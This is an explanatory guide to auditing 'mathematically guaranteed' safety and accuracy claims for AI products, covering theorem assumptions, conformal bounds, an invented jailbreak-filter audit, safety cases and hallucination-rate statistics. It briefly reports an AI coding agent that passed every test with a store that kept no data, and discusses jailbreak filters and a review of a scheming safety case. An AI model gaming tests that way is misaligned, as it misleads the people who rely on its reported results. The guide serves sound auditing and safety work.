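# How to audit mathematical-sounding safety guarantees in AI product claims

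## What is a mathematical guarantee, and how does it end up in an advertisement?

A mathematical guarantee is a statement that a property holds whenever certain stated assumptions are true. Cryptographers and operating system developers have worked with such statements for decades, and companies that sell AI products now cite them to customers. *Prove It, Part 1* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 18 June 2026), a post for startup founders on the Amazon Web Services (AWS) website, urges them to answer the question of what happens when their AI is wrong "with mathematical certainty, not just probabilistic assurance". The advertised product translates a business's own rules into formal logic and checks a chatbot's answers against them.

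Further down, the same post gives the condition: a proof shows that an answer "satisfies every constraint you defined". In the post's example, a mortgage lender requires a 20 percent down payment, but its chatbot tells a customer that 8 percent is enough. The check can catch this mistake only if the lender has put the 20 percent rule into the system, because otherwise the answer breaks no rule the check can test. A founder who remembers only "mathematical certainty" will expect much more than the check provides.

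### Theorems, models and products

A theorem has the form "if these assumptions hold, this conclusion follows". For example, suppose two smoke alarms each miss one fire in 1,000, and a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more or less likely. Then both alarms miss the same fire one time in 1,000 × 1,000, or one in a million. The theorem is true, but it doesn't show that any particular pair of alarms meets these assumptions. If both alarms share a faulty power supply, one may fail nearly every time the other does. The theorem then doesn't apply, and the chance that both miss a fire could be close to one in 1,000.

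The simplified description that a theorem is about is its model (a mathematical model, which need not have anything to do with an AI model). Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out how a result about a model becomes a fact about a machine. Their scheme, in words, is this:

(the model has the property) and (the assumptions hold for this product) ⇒ (the product has the property)

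A proof supplies only the first bracket. The second contains assumptions, which are conditions that the proof needs but does not establish, so somebody has to check them against the product, its settings and the people who use it. Li and colleagues call assumptions the "bridge" between the mathematics and the deployed system, and add that nobody should trust the guarantee if the assumptions fail.

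A guarantee can also fail the buyer when every assumption holds, because the specification, the exact property that the proof establishes, may differ from the property the buyer wants. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coding agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it stored nothing. The test values were predictable, so the program regenerated them whenever a test requested them.

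Two separate things had failed. The specification never required the store to keep the values that clients supplied, because it hadn't occurred to anyone that this needed writing down, and the test data didn't resemble real data. Fixing one problem would not have fixed the other, and Krentsel and colleagues argue that a machine-checked proof would have fixed neither. For a fixed specification and a fixed model, such a proof can rule out every violation that testing might have missed. The word "proved" covers only this guarantee, which is still worth having.

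Security and safety claims also need a threat model, which is the set of inputs or attackers that the guarantee covers. A lock that resists every pick may still open to a crowbar, so a buyer needs to know which attacks the maker considered.

### Four claims that look alike

Product pages tend to present "proven", "verified", "guaranteed" and "99.9%" in the same way, but these terms can stand for four different kinds of claim: a theorem about a system, a machine-checked proof about one output, a statistical bound, and a measured rate.

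A theorem about a system covers everything the system can do within its model. The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, is a good example because its makers publish their assumptions. *What the Proofs Assume* lists them in plain language. The proofs assume that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and that any devices that can write directly to memory are well behaved or absent. They also assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (in the version for ARM processors) are correct, along with about 1,200 lines of startup code, which the proof leaves out.

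The makers also describe their threat model on the page. The proof that secrets do not leak covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels, where an attacker learns something from how long an operation takes. The makers say outright that their hardware model does not capture every channel through which information can escape, so the conclusion holds only for the channels in the model. Vendors are rarely this candid in marketing copy. With these limits stated, a customer has a short list of things to check instead of a vague worry about thousands of lines of code.

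Other makers use the same vocabulary for much weaker claims. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a talk about seL4, Andronick warns that "verified" has several meanings. It can mean that a tool found no possible division by zero, or that all possible behavior matches a full specification. Andronick adds that even the stronger meaning does not imply zero bugs.

A machine-checked proof about one output is a narrower guarantee. A program generates an answer and a proof, and a separate checker such as Lean (a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check each step) accepts or rejects the proof. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a correct Lean proof for problem 124 on a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked on a Lean forum whether this was a big deal. Thomas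 Bloom, who maintains the website, replied that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem. Aristotle had solved the easier one, and its proof did not appear to address the harder one, from the original paper.

Nobody had made a mistake in the logic. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the Harmonic mathematician Boris Alexeev, who believed the formal statement to be faithful to the wording on the website, and the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, so that the problem as worded followed from a known result. So the proof matched the formal statement and the formal statement matched the page, but the page may not have matched what Erdős had in mind. (Bloom offered that last part as pure speculation.)

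Machines have since become better at writing the statements too. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) reports that Aristotle formally solved eight of the notebook's problems, and in most cases also wrote a correct formal statement that needed little human editing. A person still has to read every statement to find the exceptions, because Lean can't identify them. *AutoAssumption* (2026), a paper on using Lean to discover algorithms, explains that Lean checks a proof against the problem statement but does not check the statement against the field it comes from.

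A statistical bound limits how often something goes wrong on average, but guarantees nothing about any single case. Conformal prediction is a common source of such bounds in AI. It returns a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a probability the user chooses, say 90 percent. The developer takes a batch of questions with known answers, scores how badly the AI's output fits each right answer, and picks a cutoff that about 90 percent of those scores fall under. For a new question, the set consists of every candidate that scores under the cutoff. The guarantee requires the questions in the batch and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their scores are equally likely to come in any order, like cards from one shuffled deck.

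That assumption is easier to break than it sounds. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small language models on a multiple-choice benchmark, with a 90 percent coverage target. It kept the questions and models the same and changed only how coarsely the computer stores the model's numbers and the "temperature", which controls how sharply the model favors its top choice. When these settings matched those used to set the cutoff, the sets contained the right answer 90.2 percent of the time. When they did not match, the average was 63.9 percent and the worst case 50.8 percent. The effect varied a lot between models and datasets, and some mismatches did little harm or even pushed coverage above the target. Still, an operator might store the numbers more coarsely to save memory, or let users adjust the temperature,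 without knowing that a guarantee depended on either setting.

Even an intact bound of this kind guarantees less than it seems to. *CLEAR* (2025), a paper on measuring uncertainty, urges caution in presenting conformal guarantees to practitioners, because they concern coverage averaged over all cases, not for any particular kind of case. For example, a system that covers 100 percent of cases for four-fifths of its customers and 50 percent for the remaining fifth meets a 90 percent target exactly.

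A measured rate comes from running the product on some cases and counting the results, with no theorem behind it. This is often the best evidence available. For the quality of a chatbot's answers it may be the only kind, because, as *AutoAssumption* notes, that quality depends on statistics of the data that nobody understands well enough to build a proof on. But decimal places can make a rate look more precise than the number of cases justifies. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease and tested them on 61 patients. All five scored 1.000 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

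With 61 patients, one more mistake moves accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 0.984 just means 60 right out of 61, and the third decimal adds no information. One of the five models had a perfect ranking score of 1.000, yet at its normal cutoff it cleared only 9 of the 23 healthy patients and flagged the other 14 as ill. On 97 patients from a hospital in another country, the ranking scores fell to between 0.48 and 0.58. Eniolade reasonably calls this a stress test rather than a proper validation, because the disease was much rarer in the second group, and 7 of the 24 inputs were missing and had to be filled in with typical values. Someone who saw only "1.000" on a product page would not learn any of this.

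### How the conditions drop out

In this invented example, a company sells an assistant that answers questions about tax forms. Its researchers prove a theorem about a filter that withholds doubtful answers, and the claim then appears in three documents in turn.

| Document (invented) | Wording (invented) |
|---|---|
| Research paper | "If users' questions come from the same source as our test questions, and the model's settings stay fixed, then on average at most 1% of the answers that the filter releases are wrong." |
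| Press release | "Researchers prove that at most 1% of answers are wrong." |
| Product page | "Mathematically proven 99% accurate." |

The press release omits the source of the questions, the fixed settings and the filter. The product page presents an upper limit on wrong answers as a description of the whole product. Suppose the filter withholds 400 of every 1,000 answers. The theorem allows an average of 6 wrong answers among the remaining 600, so the customer gets about 594 right answers per 1,000 questions. Most people would take "99% accurate" to mean 990 right answers. Each edit was a reasonable way to shorten the text, and the person who wrote the last line may never have read the paper.

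Real claims lose their conditions in much the same way. In a press release of 28 July 2025, Harmonic called Aristotle "the only AI model built from the ground up to be hallucination-free". The release is largely about mathematics, but it does not limit the claim to any domain, and it recommends the model for high-stakes uses in the real world. Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, did limit the claim in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content*, saying that the company guarantees an absence of hallucinations "within the domains that Aristotle supports", which are domains of quantitative reasoning.

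Both versions can appear in the same interview. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language*, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and works at AWS, explains that "you state the property you care about" and the proof shows that it holds in every case. AWS vice president Byron Cook ends the interview by saying, "Mathematical proof gives certainty that a system cannot misbehave." Cook leaves out the specification that de Moura includes, so each reader will take "misbehave" to mean whatever they fear.

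Some of a guarantee's conditions never reach the advertisement because the researchers didn't write them down. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 research papers on computer-controlled physical systems. They found that the papers often left conditions on sensors and perception vague and rarely stated conditions on neural networks explicitly.

### Safety-washing and AI washing

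Safety-washing means misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that its maker puts safety first. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, proposed the word by analogy with greenwashing, which means making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. A company can safety-wash by publicizing a safety team that has little power, or by picking whichever notion of safety suits it and working on that. Theorems work well for the second method because a company can substitute a property that is easy to prove for the one customers care about.

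In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) later used the word in a different sense, to mean misrepresenting gains in an AI model's general capability as progress on safety. They showed that scores on many safety benchmarks largely track general capability, which makes this easy to do.

One objection to the word is that safety-washing is much harder to show than greenwashing. An outsider can measure a factory's emissions or see how a farm treats its animals, but nobody agrees on what AI safety requires, so the charge may become a way to attack anyone with a different approach. One reply is that the right approach to the climate or to humane farming is less settled than the objection supposes. The objection is strong when the charge is about a sentence like "we take safety seriously", but much weaker when it is about a mathematical claim, because a theorem depends on stated assumptions.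 People with opposite views on AI safety can use the steps in the next section to settle together whether a product meets those assumptions.

AI washing, unlike safety-washing, means exaggerating what a product's AI does or claiming AI that the product doesn't have. Fernandes, Glonina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Washing*, an article for the International Trademark Association, trace the term to regulators and give the startup Nate as an example. In April 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission filed a complaint against Nate's former chief executive, alleging that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere had manually entered the orders that AI was supposedly completing. A vendor can safety-wash without AI washing when its AI is real and its proof is correct, but the customer comes away believing something the proof does not support.

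An advertisement can create a false impression without anyone intending it. A hurried summary can mislead as easily as a lie, and so can a true theorem if the page leaves out its conditions. Under US advertising law, which a later section covers, an advertisement can also be deceptive without being literally false, as Truth in Advertising's *Truth Is Not Always a Defense* explains. The 1983 policy statement on deception from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats leaving out material information as one way to mislead.

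## How do you take such a claim apart?

Auditing a mathematical claim means finding the theorem behind it, checking the theorem's assumptions against the product, and working out how much of the advertised sentence is left. It takes seven steps:

1. Copy the claim word for word, with its date. Companies edit their web pages, and a paraphrase easily loses the one word that matters.
2. Find the result it rests on, which may be a theorem, a machine-checked proof or a test. The vendor may have borrowed it from researchers who have never seen the product.
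3. Write that result as "if A1 to An, then C", where A1 to An are the assumptions and C is the conclusion.
4. Match every symbol in the result to a part of the product.
5. Mark each assumption true, false or unknown for this product, and name the evidence.
6. Recompute the number from the vendor's own figures.
7. Compare C with the property advertised, then write the strongest claim that survives.

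An outsider will mark many assumptions "unknown", which leaves the claim unsupported but doesn't make it false.

### The steps applied to an invented claim

The vendor, product and documents in this example are invented. On 1 December 2026, the vendor's product page reads, "Our filter is mathematically guaranteed to block 99.9% of harmful requests." The filter monitors chatbot conversations and ends any in which the user seems to be jailbreaking the chatbot, which means talking it into answers that its maker trained it to refuse.

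A footnote leads to the vendor's technical paper, which cites a sound theorem. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) proves it as a special case of a more general result in *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). *Conf-Guard* does not advertise a figure of 99.9 percent for anything.

Their method is a form of conformal prediction. It scores a conversation after every turn, with low scores for likely jailbreaks, and ends the conversation when the score falls to a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer collects n attack conversations and labels the point in each by which the filter must step in. The method then picks the most lenient threshold that would have stopped enough of them in time. "Enough" is a share of at least γ × (n + 1) / n, where γ (gamma) is the block rate that the developer wants. In "if, then" form, the theorem is:

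- A1: the n collected attacks and the new attack are exchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them all together.
- A2: the developer chose the scoring method independently of all these conversations.
- A3: the filter runs at the threshold that the rule gives, or at a stricter one.
- C: with probability at least γ, the filter stops the new attack before the user sees an unsafe answer.

The next step is to find out what each symbol means. According to the invented technical paper, γ is 0.999 and n is 500, the number of attack conversations that contractors wrote in spring 2026. The score comes from the vendor's own classifier, and the "new attack" is whatever a customer's users try. The labels, which are easy to overlook, depend on what the contractors considered unsafe, so "harmful" on the product page means whatever those contractors took it to mean. Missing or contested definitions are common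 in AI testing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for language models and found that more than half had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all.

| Assumption | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A1: exchangeable attacks | False for methods invented since spring 2026, unknown for the rest | Attackers keep changing their methods |
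| A2: independent scoring method | Unknown | The vendor has not published the classifier's training data |
| A3: threshold from the rule | False for customers who chose a more lenient setting | The user documentation describes a sensitivity slider |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that A1 is a problem because people constantly develop new jailbreak techniques. They also deliberately broke the assumption by setting the threshold with some attack strategies and testing it on others. The filter still reached its target in most cases, but not all. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that detectors get worse when new attack methods appear, and describes a monitor built to warn operators when recent attacks match no known method.

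The arithmetic turns up something worse. For γ = 0.999 and n = 500, the share of collected attacks that the threshold must stop is

0.999 × 501 / 500 ≈ 1.001

or 100.1 percent of them. No threshold can do that, so the rule falls back on ending every conversation before it starts. This satisfies the theorem, since a filter that blocks everything also blocks every attack, but nobody would buy it. The vendor's customers do get to talk to their chatbots, so the filter cannot be running at the threshold that the theorem prescribes for 99.9 percent. A3 is therefore false for every customer. A usable filter would need at least 999 collected attacks to reach 99.9 percent, and would have to stop every one of them. With 500, the highest rate available is 500/501, or 99.8 percent. That looks like a small correction, but it allows twice as many attacks through.

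C also differs from the advertised property. It covers whole attack conversations, while the product page refers to "requests", and one attack may consist of a dozen harmless-looking requests. The probability in C is also an average over all the batches of attacks that the vendor might have collected, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains for the general theorem. The theorem therefore permits a case where a vendor with an unlucky batch ends up with a filter that stays below the target.

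The biggest omission is that C puts no limit on how many harmless conversations the filter ends. Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off on six datasets. When they set the filter to end 5 percent of harmless conversations and let it read the chatbot's answers, between 3.4 and 47.2 percent of attacks still succeeded. The highest rate came from human-written attacks on a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be compliant. At a setting that customers might tolerate, the researchers' own filter therefore fell well short of 99.9 percent.

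The strongest claim the vendor can defend is something like this: "On average, the filter stops at least 99.8% of attack conversations before the user sees an unsafe answer, provided that new attacks come from the same source as the 500 we collected in spring 2026, we did not use those 500 to build the scoring method, and the filter runs at a threshold that stopped all 500 in time." The vendor can't fairly shorten this to "stopped all 500 attacks in testing", because it would have chosen the threshold to stop all 500.

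### Which documents to compare

The invented vendor, like many real ones, has published four documents about the filter. It helps to copy each document's statements about the same property into a table.

| Document (invented) | Wording (invented) |
|---|---|
| Product page | "Mathematically guaranteed to block 99.9% of harmful requests." |
| Technical paper | "We calibrated the filter on 500 attack conversations in English." |
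| User documentation | "Lower the sensitivity if the filter ends too many legitimate conversations." |
| Terms of service | "We do not warrant that the filter will detect any particular content." |

Documentation often contains limits that the product page lacks because different people write the two for different readers. Marketing staff write the product page for people who haven't bought yet. Engineers write the documentation for people who have, and who will complain if, for example, a feature doesn't work in Spanish. Lawyers write the terms to limit what the company owes when something goes wrong.

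Microsoft (2025) warned users of its Copilot chatbot, in terms effective from 24 October 2025, that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and that they shouldn't rely on it for important advice. After people noticed the sentence, a Microsoft spokesperson called it "legacy language" from Copilot's days as a search companion in Bing and said the company would change it at the next update, according to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*. The article also quotes xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic giving milder warnings about errors. When a whole industry disclaims accuracy, a disclaimer is weak evidence about any single product. An auditor can learn much more from a specific limit in the documentation, such as a supported language or a maximum length.

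The documents also have to be about the same product. Microsoft's 2025 terms exclude Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office software, unless that product's own terms say otherwise. On 18 August, Microsoft (2026) published a Transparency Note explaining how Copilot works, but it covers only individuals signed in with a personal account. Organizations have a separate document.

A vendor can't fix a false headline by putting the truth somewhere else. The FTC's staff guidance *.com Disclosures* (2013) says that a disclosure "cannot cure a false claim". It advises advertisers to build limits into the claim itself where practical, and not to leave necessary ones to the terms of use.

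### What an outsider can establish

Anyone with an account can test a product, but the form of the claim determines what a test can settle. One counterexample refutes a universal claim (one that uses "never", "always" or "every"). If a vendor advertises an assistant that never invents a source, a single invented source is enough to refute the claim. It would remain unproven even after 10,000 genuine sources. The tester should keep the input, output, date and product version so that the vendor can reproduce the failure and reply to it.

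A rate is harder to refute. The invented filter's 99.9 percent allows for some misses, so one successful attack proves little. Five successes in 100 independent attempts would be strong evidence against the claim, because a filter that missed one attack in 1,000 would do that badly less than once in 10 million such tests. The vendor could still answer that the tester's attacks were unlike the 500 it had collected. If so, the guarantee never covered attackers who choose their own methods, and nothing on the product page indicated this to customers.

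Passed tests can only put an upper limit on how often the product fails, not prove the exact rate. The next section calculates how many tests a given limit requires.

Some assumptions will stay "unknown" however hard an outsider tries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. It recommends that independent auditors see confidential material, and it defines four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

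Their proposal is for the companies that build the most capable AI models, but a buyer with a spreadsheet can use one part of it. Each finding should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them is no longer true. An audit of the hypothetical filter would lapse when the vendor replaced its classifier.

### What to ask the vendor for

A buyer has more leverage than an ordinary outsider, at least before signing. These five requests cover most of what the seven steps need:

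- The theorem, with a reference precise enough to look up.
- The assumptions, each with the vendor's evidence that the product meets it, and a note of which updates or settings would break it.
- The test data, or a sample of it, with an account of where it came from and who labeled it.
- The sample size, with the number of failures and the number of harmless cases that the product got wrong.
- A contractual warranty for the advertised property, in the same words as the advertisement.

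Public bodies and nonprofits give buyers similar advice. The Australian government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (2026) tells them to look for "Evidence of testing, not just assurances". It also tells them to ask how the supplier tested the system for their type of use, and whether they can try updates before the updates take effect. Open Contracting Partnership (2026) advises government purchasers to ask for real-world data instead of benchmarks from controlled environments, and to pay for a pilot before full deployment. A pilot also helps when the vendor has a good reason for secrecy. For example, a company that sells a jailbreak filter may not want to share its working jailbreaks, but the buyer can test the filter with some of its own.

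Vendors will probably resist the warranty most. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026), a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that standard agreements for AI products often disclaim any warranty of accuracy or fitness for purpose. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that only 17 percent of a sample of AI contracts included a warranty that the product will match its documentation, compared with 42 percent of ordinary contracts for online software. The last request in the list is there because even that warranty wouldn't help the invented filter's customers, since the 99.9 percent appears on the product page and not in the documentation.

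Asking for a warranty may work. TermScout, the contract-analysis company that supplied Mack's figures, has also compared vendors' first drafts with negotiated contracts for online software in general. About 34 percent of 586 drafts included a documentation warranty, sometimes with exceptions, compared with 68 percent of 90 negotiated contracts. TermScout sells help with such negotiations, and customers who negotiate are probably bigger than those who don't, so asking may not account for the whole difference.

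Mack writes that vendors argue rigid warranties are hard to enforce because AI is probabilistic. That argument is fair when a customer wants every answer to be right, but weak when the company has advertised a rate, because a contract can specify the test, the number of cases and the number of failures that trigger a refund. If a vendor calls a figure mathematically guaranteed but won't warrant it, the buyer should ask which of the guarantee's assumptions the vendor doubts.

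### Safety cases

Engineers have an established form for this kind of work, the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say it was formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later used for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

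A common layout separates the claim, the argument and the evidence. For the invented filter, the claim would be the long sentence left after the audit. The evidence would be the 500 labeled attacks and the vendor's records of how it built the classifier. The argument would be the theorem and the reasons for believing each assumption. Authors tend to skip the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published AI example that put evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument to connect them. A product page that puts a test score next to the word "safe" has the same gap.

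*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes two ways a well-structured safety argument can still fail: its evidence may be too weak for the confidence required, or other evidence may contradict its claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports both problems in that case.

Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It said such harm would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (roughly, the model's understanding of its own circumstances), and that tests showed the model lacked one or the other. The reviewers praised the clear structure and the decision to publish the tests. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model doesn't reliably show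 these abilities on the tested tasks. They found only "weak confirmation" of the claim that matters, which is that the model lacks these abilities in actual use.

The reviewers also attacked the premise that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". This is a universal claim, so one counterexample is enough to refute it, and they offered two. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after bad code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The reviewers had set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion, so only the CrowdStrike case meets it. Both cases were accidents, so Google DeepMind could narrow the premise to people who intend harm, but it would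 then need evidence for the narrower version. The reviewers found no case studies or formal threat modeling behind the original.

In fairness, Google DeepMind had itself listed several weaknesses in its argument. The reviewers held the document to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether the company had used it for one. They also described the gaps as typical of the field.

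Who writes the safety case also matters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that developers who write their own may set out to demonstrate safety instead of assessing it impartially. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. They also discuss an objection from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that the format harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence from the start of design until the system is retired, whereas most AI safety cases so far only justify a finished product.

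The outside review by Barrett and colleagues took six people about one day a week over three months. They note that closer contact with the developer would have let them reject the case early, based on problems they found near the start, and ask for the missing information before going further. The same shortcut works for product claims, since there is little point in checking a vendor's figures if the vendor can't define "harmful".

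## What does a claimed error rate promise, and what would prove it?

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that reads patients' records and drafts summaries of their condition and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000", using "hallucination" for output that is incorrect or misleading. In September 2024 the company settled with the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, who disputed the figure.

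In a press release of 18 September 2024, the Texas Attorney General alleged that Pieces "made deceptive claims". The next paragraph contains a weaker allegation, that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals". At least four major Texas hospitals used the product. The release gives no error rate of its own.

Pieces paid no fine. For five years, whenever it advertises a metric, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the number, or have an independent auditor substantiate the metric. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, Pieces must also give customers documentation on the types of data and models used in the product, its intended uses and its known risks.

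Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and says it reported its hallucination rate accurately. It told The HIPAA Journal that the press release misrepresented the agreement, which doesn't mention the safety of its products. It also pointed out that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by severity. That fairly explains why Pieces built its own system, but it also means a hospital couldn't know what "severe" covered unless Pieces explained it. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company also advertised the same figure, less than 0.001 percent, as its "critical hallucination rate."

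A year earlier, in a press release of 9 August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced a severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%", a limit 100 times higher than its later figure, and said that it guaranteed the rate by contract. Few vendors offer such a guarantee, but it only establishes who pays for errors and doesn't show how many occur. The summary at the top of the release gives the rate as "<.001", which is the same limit written as a proportion. Adding a percent sign would change the limit to 1 in 100,000, so an auditor should check the unit as carefully as the digits.

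Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in September 2025 and used its software in a new product, SmarterNotes (Dallas Innovates, *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*). The SmarterNotes product page, SmarterDx's *Capture clinical intelligence in every note*, mentions "minimizing hallucination risks" but gives no rate.

### How many outputs someone has to grade

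Neither side's announcement contains the evidence that would settle the dispute, but anyone can work out how much of it there would have to be. Suppose the software makes a severe error in a share p of its summaries, and a tester grades n summaries and finds no severe errors. If errors in different summaries are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out any p that would make a clean run happen less than 5 percent of the time. The highest p that survives is the one for which

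(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, if a system makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. A vendor that saw no errors therefore needs about 3/r trials to support an advertised error rate of r.

| Claim | Graded summaries needed, with no severe error |
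|---|---|
| Less than 0.1% (Pieces, August 2023) | about 3,000 |
| Less than 1 per 100,000 (Pieces, later) | about 300,000 |
| Less than 1 per 1,000,000 (Pieces' stated aim in 2023) | about 3,000,000 |

A single severe error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the vendor would then need about 470,000 summaries to support a rate of 1 per 100,000. With two errors, it would need about 630,000. The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate of the true rate. A product whose true rate is exactly 1 per 100,000 would pass the 300,000-summary test one time in 20, and a perfect product would get the same limit. A later section covers another vendor's claim involving a rate of 3.4 errors per million, which would take about 880,000 clean outputs to support.

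Ordinary medical studies are much smaller than this. Researchers at Stanford built an AI agent to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctors what happened in hospital, and tried it in a 24-bed unit (Stanford University, 2026). According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), doctors gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries. They rated 88 as having no potential for harm, one as likely to cause moderate harm and none as likely to cause severe harm. By the rule of three, the rate of severe harm could still be as high as 3 percent, or 3,000 per 100,000. That may be good enough for a hospital where doctors review every draft, but it can't support a claim with five decimal places.

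Companies often announce how many outputs their product has generated, but only the outputs somebody has checked count toward n. Pieces had generated 1 million summaries by August 2023 and, according to Fierce Healthcare, more than 5.4 million by the time of the settlement, but the 2023 release doesn't give the number checked against patients' records. If a check takes five minutes, 300,000 checks would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A large team could do this, and Pieces does describe human supervision as part of its method, so the figure is possible, but the company could easily describe a project that large.

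The doctors who use the summaries don't necessarily provide the missing grades. In the 2023 release, a chief medical officer at a customer hospital praises "the low percentage of edits" that clinicians made. But Taylor (2026) reports that in a 2026 pilot of AI-written notes, the average share of words a doctor changed ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent across doctors. Differences that large probably reflect the doctors' habits as well as the notes. When a doctor changes nothing, the note may be correct, or the doctor may not have read it closely.

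The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but errors in hospital summaries can easily be linked. Pieces' first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or about 14 per patient. If the software misreads an allergy on Monday, Tuesday's summary may well repeat the mistake. In the extreme case, where a patient's summaries are either all wrong or all right, a million graded summaries provide only as much information as 72,000. Even with no severe errors among them, the upper limit on the error rate would be 3/72,000, or about 4 per 100,000. Real errors are unlikely to be that tightly linked, so the effective sample size is probably between 72,000 and a million. A vendor can avoid the problem by grading one summary per patient.

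### What changes the rate when the product stays the same

Even if graders found no errors in 300,000 outputs, that would support the claim only as the graders understood it. Several choices unrelated to the software can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

One of them is the line between severe errors and the rest. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 AI-written notes sentence by sentence against transcripts of the consultations. They called a hallucination "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. By that definition, 84 of the 191 hallucinated sentences were major. Abridge, a company that sells AI note-taking software, reserves "major" for errors that most clinicians would expect to harm care, or that carry a real chance of substantial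 harm. An invented symptom that might lead to one unnecessary blood test could be major under the first definition but not under Abridge's.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) criticizes the opposite habit of counting all hallucinations as equally bad. It proposes scoring a medical answer by its risky language, such as instructions to start a treatment or mentions of dangerous drugs. The method is easy to apply consistently, but it measures how much damage the words could do if someone acted on them, not whether they are clinically correct.

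A "hallucination rate" also leaves out information the software should have included but didn't. Asgari and colleagues found 286 major omissions in the same notes, more than three times the number of major hallucinations. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy can be as dangerous as one that falsely reports a healthy heart, but the omission would not raise the hallucination rate.

The denominator matters just as much. Asgari and colleagues' headline figure for hallucinations is 1.47 percent, which sounds low partly because it is a share of sentences, and a note has about 29 of them. Their 84 major hallucinations can produce any of these rates:

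| Denominator | Calculation | Rate of major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 84 / 450 | 18.7 per 100 notes |
| Sentences | 84 / 12,999 | 0.65 per 100 sentences |
| Words (assuming 10 per sentence) | 84 / 129,990 | 0.065 per 100 words |

A doctor cares about the first row. Some notes may have had several major hallucinations, so the share of notes with at least one may be below 18.7 percent. The notes came from 18 experimental setups, some of which worked badly, so these numbers don't describe any product on the market.

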